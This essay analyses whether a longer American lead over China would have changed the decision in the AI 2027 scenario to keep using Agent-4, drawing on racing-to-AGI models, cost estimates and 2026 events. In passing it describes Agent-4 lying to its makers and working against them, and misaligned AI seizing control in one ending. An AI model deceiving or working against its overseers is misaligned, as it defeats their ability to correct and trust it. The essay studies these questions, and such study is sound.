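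## Whether a longer lead would change American decisions

The theft in AI 2027 affects the decision about Agent-4 mainly by making Americans believe their lead is short. A pause then looks like surrender to China, so OpenBrain keeps using a model that its own safety researchers distrust. If the company and the government would have made the same choice with a lead of six or eight months, the theft shortens the lead without changing the outcome.

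The two arguments for keeping Agent-4 in use are that China could catch up if the US stopped using it and that the evidence against it is circumstantial. A longer lead would weaken only the first, so anyone who found the evidence too thin could still vote to continue.

AI Futures Project has the committee vote 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, with the same two-month US lead in both. Public pressure and the members' fear of misalignment decide the vote in the slowdown ending, so a short lead doesn't rule out a pause in the scenario. But a longer lead could still matter, because the result would reverse if two members changed sides.

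### A pause with six or eight months in hand

OpenBrain's leaders fear that pausing alone would give China the lead. That fear is reasonable if DeepCent is two months behind, since it could catch up in about three months if OpenBrain stopped completely. At the same research speed, DeepCent would need eight and a half months to close a six-month gap and more than eleven to close an eight-month gap.

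The safety researchers need much less time than that. By November in the slowdown ending, they have caught Agent-4 lying, shut it down and trained a more transparent replacement, Safer-1. Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so the lead shrinks quickly. The President protects it by having OpenBrain's American competitors sell the company most of their computing power. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have done the same safety work without buying its competitors' computing power.

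A longer lead would therefore have given the committee time to pause, but it might still not have chosen to. In the ending where OpenBrain races on, DeepCent is three months behind by November. China's leader has seen evidence that advanced AI may be misaligned, and he offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. In October the lead was too short to risk, but OpenBrain's leaders now treat it as a reason to continue. They ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

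A six-month lead might also have seemed too valuable to give up. In AI Futures Project's scenario, American defence officials wonder in August whether AI could become so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent defenceless. Officials who believed this might see a pause as throwing away a decisive military advantage.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why a short lead encourages risk. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

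A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk if

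s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. It wins either way, but a closer competitor forces it to take more risk.

In this model, one unit of capability is what a team gives up by going from no precautions to complete safety. Suppose complete safety would delay OpenBrain by ten months. A two-month lead would then give a Δ of 0.2.

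| OpenBrain's lead | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 60% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0% |
| 8 months | 20% | 0% |

If making the AI completely safe took only two months, even the two-month lead would be enough. So the effect of the theft on safety depends on how long the safety work takes, and nobody in the story knows that when the committee votes.

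Halving enmity (e) has the same effect as doubling the lead (Δ). An official who thinks that losing the race would put China in control of the future has an e close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. They also think that racing makes catastrophe more likely and that cooperation could secure most of the benefits. An official persuaded by this would have a lower e and accept more precautions with the same lead.

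### When knowing more makes the race riskier

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know different amounts. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is large, capability decides most races and cutting precautions gains little. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster if e = 1 and μ = 1.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4 |
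|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 60% |
| Only its own | 50% | 82% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 73% |

In both cases, the race is safest when no team knows where anyone stands. A team without that information gains little by cutting its safety slightly, because the cut changes the winner only if the teams are almost level. A leader that knows its competitor is right behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, though, full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability.

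The theft tells the Americans which model DeepCent has. OpenBrain knows its own capability with or without the theft, and in the high-enmity example, learning the competitor's capability as well raises the risk only from 50% to 52%. The theft therefore probably does more harm by shortening the lead than by revealing DeepCent's capability.

The model also assumes that decision-makers without information expect an average competitor, but real officials might assume the worst. Even if China hadn't stolen Agent-2 and the US had actually led by eight months, officials in Washington could still have doubted that lead because they feared a secret Chinese project or an undetected theft.

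*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that in a later version of the model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so teams can't watch one another and respond. In the paper's own model, companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their competitors stop too. If they can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give in first.

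A small gap between the two sides can even help if both can pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research gradually catches up. In some cases, evenly matched companies both pause while their AI is only slightly beyond what is safe, but race once it is far beyond. If the danger is low enough, they can't sustain a permanent joint pause.

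A longer lead therefore makes it easier for OpenBrain to pause alone, but it gives the United States less reason to offer China a treaty to pause together. In the story, American officials already prefer increasing their lead to negotiating. China wants an agreement because it is behind, and it would presumably want one even more if it were eight months behind.

### What safety measures cost

Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that many safety measures cost too little for a few months' lead to affect whether to adopt them. He estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. The main American safety bills would require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander guesses that the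 testing would cost a company about $25 million, while training a model like GPT-6 might cost $25 billion or more. People at AI companies told him that delays and added complexity would bring the total to about 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for likely future requirements, such as outside audits and ways to verify where chips are.

If the rules raised costs by 2%, they would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years and each doubling of compute is worth equally much time, that would shorten the American lead by three to six days. Alexander accepts that many heavier rules could change the outcome of a close race. By the same method, ten rules that each added 10% to costs would shorten the lead by five to ten months. But selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold, which would shorten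 the lead by eight to 17 months.

These figures don't settle whether the company should shelve Agent-4, its best model. Doing so would cost far more than 2%, and Alexander notes that most people who want a pause want China to pause as well. But his argument shows that the two-month lag is a poor excuse to skip cheap precautions, such as testing Agent-4 more thoroughly before relying on it.

The essay also suggests that a longer lead wouldn't end the political argument. Alexander wrote it because people were citing China as a reason to oppose rules that would cost 1% or 2%, although he thought America was one to two years ahead. He gives the example of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who strongly opposed safety regulation while trying to loosen controls on chip exports. If people oppose such cheap rules because of the race even when America leads by a year or more, a six-month lead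 probably wouldn't persuade them to accept a pause.

### Competitors at home

OpenBrain would also have to worry about American competitors, which the AI Futures Project puts three to nine months behind it. Without the theft, DeepCent would be six to eight months behind, and some of the American companies would probably be closer. If OpenBrain stopped, one of them might overtake it before DeepCent did.

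This would give the company's executives a good reason to continue, but it should matter less to the government. The President can restrain American companies, and in the slowdown ending he effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five largest competitors, but he can't do that to DeepCent. The competitors also want to slow down, or at least want OpenBrain to. In July they call for immediate regulation because they can no longer keep up. An oversight committee that includes government officials could therefore solve the domestic problem with a rule that applies to every American company. Agreeing on a rule with China would be much harder.

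*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much commercial competition could contribute to racing. In the model, three companies divide their compute between research, safety and customers. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' profits, but a company that reaches advanced AI earlier is more likely to become the commercial leader. When they compete, the companies take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

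Even without the commercial prize, each company has reasons to hurry, because it wants its profits sooner and bears only a third of the danger that its speed creates. According to Gan, these reasons account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed to make the companies race this fast, and the contest for leadership accounts for the rest. Removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common limit, or 69% if Gan instead starts from a catastrophe risk of 25%.

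These results don't establish why companies race, because Gan assumes how fast they race and then sets the strength of the commercial contest to produce that speed. Any other motive, including fear of China, would be counted as commercial. The model shows that commercial competition could be enough to cause a dangerous race, but not that it is the main cause of the real one.

In Gan's model, a company that halved the share of its compute going to research would finish about four months later. A six-month lead would cover that delay, but a two-month lead wouldn't. The delay may be different in AI 2027, where development is faster than in Gan's model.

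Leaks don't always encourage racing. Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common limit, because nobody could get ahead by hurrying. In AI 2027, however, OpenBrain still gains from moving fast after the theft, because it loses one model, tightens its security and expects to pull ahead again.

American companies were also already promoting a race with China, without needing a theft of model weights to justify it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement addressed to Donald Trump, with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, placed it in the *Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Transformer argues that the story of a race serves the companies' interests. With a six-month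 lead, OpenBrain's executives would have had the same interest in promoting that story, though less convincing evidence for it.

### What the theft adds besides months

The theft also shows American officials that China is willing to attack an American company to get ahead. In the race model, it probably raises hostility (e) and shrinks the lead (Δ), and both changes make the leader less careful. After the cyberattacks and military moves that follow, a proposal to trust China for even a few months would be hard to defend. A failed theft might have caused much of the same hostility.

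The security response also reduces the influence of the OpenBrain employees most likely to argue for a pause. When staff have to get government clearances, the company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers. That fear isn't specific to China, but the theft makes strict clearances much easier to justify.

Fear of another theft also makes OpenBrain more dependent on Agent-4. The company puts it in charge of cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so high. If OpenBrain then shelved Agent-4, it would lose its best defence against Chinese hackers as well as its best researcher.

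Better security helps anyone who wants to pause, because a lead is worth little during a pause if China can steal the leader's latest model. Without the February theft, OpenBrain might have had an eight-month lead and poor security, and officials could reasonably have worried about losing the lead overnight. Alexander makes a related point about California's SB 53, a safety law requiring large developers to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

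The government would probably get involved even without the theft. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities before the theft, when officials learn how good Agent-2 is at hacking. Some of them are already discussing nationalisation. The oversight committee results from the leaked memo about Agent-4 and the public reaction to it, which could have happened however far behind DeepCent was.

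### The tabletop exercise

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, China has the stolen weights from the start of every game, so the exercise doesn't test how people behave with a longer lead, though it could have been a good way to do so. The project says 8 to 14 people play for four hours. Past players include congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

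With this start, the American players never begin with a comfortable lead. If they consider a pause, they have to assume that China can continue from almost the same point. They also know from the outset that China has just stolen from them. The Chinese players have little reason to offer concessions to get back into the race. This probably makes racing more attractive, but the games can't show by how much.

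The results still vary widely. Most games end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. In some, the governments pay too little attention and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the games. Stolen weights at the start evidently don't determine how a game ends, which fits the two different votes in AI 2027.

The exercises may also have affected the scenario, since the team drew on them when writing it. If those games started the same way, the team learned how people behave after a theft but had little evidence about how they behave without one. The project could test behavior without a theft by running games in which the theft fails and DeepCent is six months behind. A few dozen games would reveal only a large difference, and players know they are in a game, but the results would be more direct evidence than anything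 available now.

### American reactions in 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the American lead look shorter without any known theft of weights. The US government accused Moonshot of distillation and, by November, was cracking down on China's access to chips and American models. It didn't respond by pushing American companies to go faster. Slowing down remained politically possible, even though some commentators thought America's lead was gone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up.

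On 29 September, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised safety controls and audits, but the accord includes no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan expects it to have no effect on their pace, since each company still gains as much as before from moving faster. With Chinese models a few months behind, the companies have accepted common safety rules but have not yet agreed to a common speed limit.

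Amodei then announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. This is some evidence that a leading company will accept a delay even when Chinese competitors are only four to eight months behind and American ones are closer.

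But the delay shortened Anthropic's lead very little. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic was four months ahead of the best Chinese models, it gave up about 2% of that lead. OpenBrain's safety researchers are asking their company to give up much more of its lead, and they have evidence that something is wrong.

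Another of Anthropic's measures is closer to the decision in the story. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If OpenBrain had done this with Agent-4, it would have spent two weeks working with Agent-3, at a multiplier of about 25 instead of 50, and lost about a week's progress at Agent-4's pace. Even a two-month lead is long enough for that delay, and the safety team would have had two weeks to test Agent-4 before the company came to depend on it.

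The events of 2026 are only a partial guide to October 2027. In 2026, AI was speeding up research much less, so a month's delay mattered less, and nobody had shown a government committee evidence that a particular model was working against its makers. That evidence might make a pause more acceptable, but with research moving faster, a pause would also lose more progress.

### The China race as a plot device

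The critic SE Gyges, who called the arms race the main conflict in AI 2027, also thinks it defeats the scenario's purpose of warning about unsafe AI. Gyges argues that people in Washington read the scenario as a warning about losing to China, and expects politicians who have to choose between a pause and beating China to choose beating China every time. Gyges also thinks the arms race story helps OpenAI justify government funding and light regulation, and that Kokotajlo absorbed the company's outlook while working there.

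Remarks by Vice President JD Vance offer some support for the point about Washington. On Ross Douthat's podcast, Vance said he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He didn't mention how far ahead America was. For someone who reasons this way, whether China would pause matters more than whether it is two months or eight months behind.

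Defenders of the scenario read the same interview differently. One pointed out that Washington had been preoccupied with competing with China for more than a decade, so AI 2027 didn't create that concern. He or she also saw the vice president's not immediately rejecting a pause as a sign of progress. Others replied that Kokotajlo held similar views before joining OpenAI and had been willing to give up a great deal of OpenAI equity to remain free to criticise the company.

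The plot offers another reply, because in the ending where OpenBrain races on, America stays ahead of China and humanity still loses control to misaligned AI. The outcome depends more on whether the AI is aligned than on which country builds it first, and more on the committee's vote than on the theft. A reader who concludes that America must win at any cost has missed this, though Gyges could answer that a thriller about Chinese spies makes that mistake easy to make.

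The criticism applies more to the rivalry with China than to the theft. If Chinese spies had failed in February, China would still have pooled its chips, DeepCent would have been trying to catch up, and OpenBrain's leaders could have warned the committee about China. But they would have had to say China was eight months behind instead of two, which is a much weaker argument for keeping a suspect model in use.

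The effect of a longer lead would depend on the government making the decision. Kokotajlo has said that the government in AI 2027 is incompetent and influenced by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent one would act differently. A competent government might have used an eight-month lead to investigate Agent-4. But the government in the story turns down a treaty because it is winning, so it might well have found another reason to continue.
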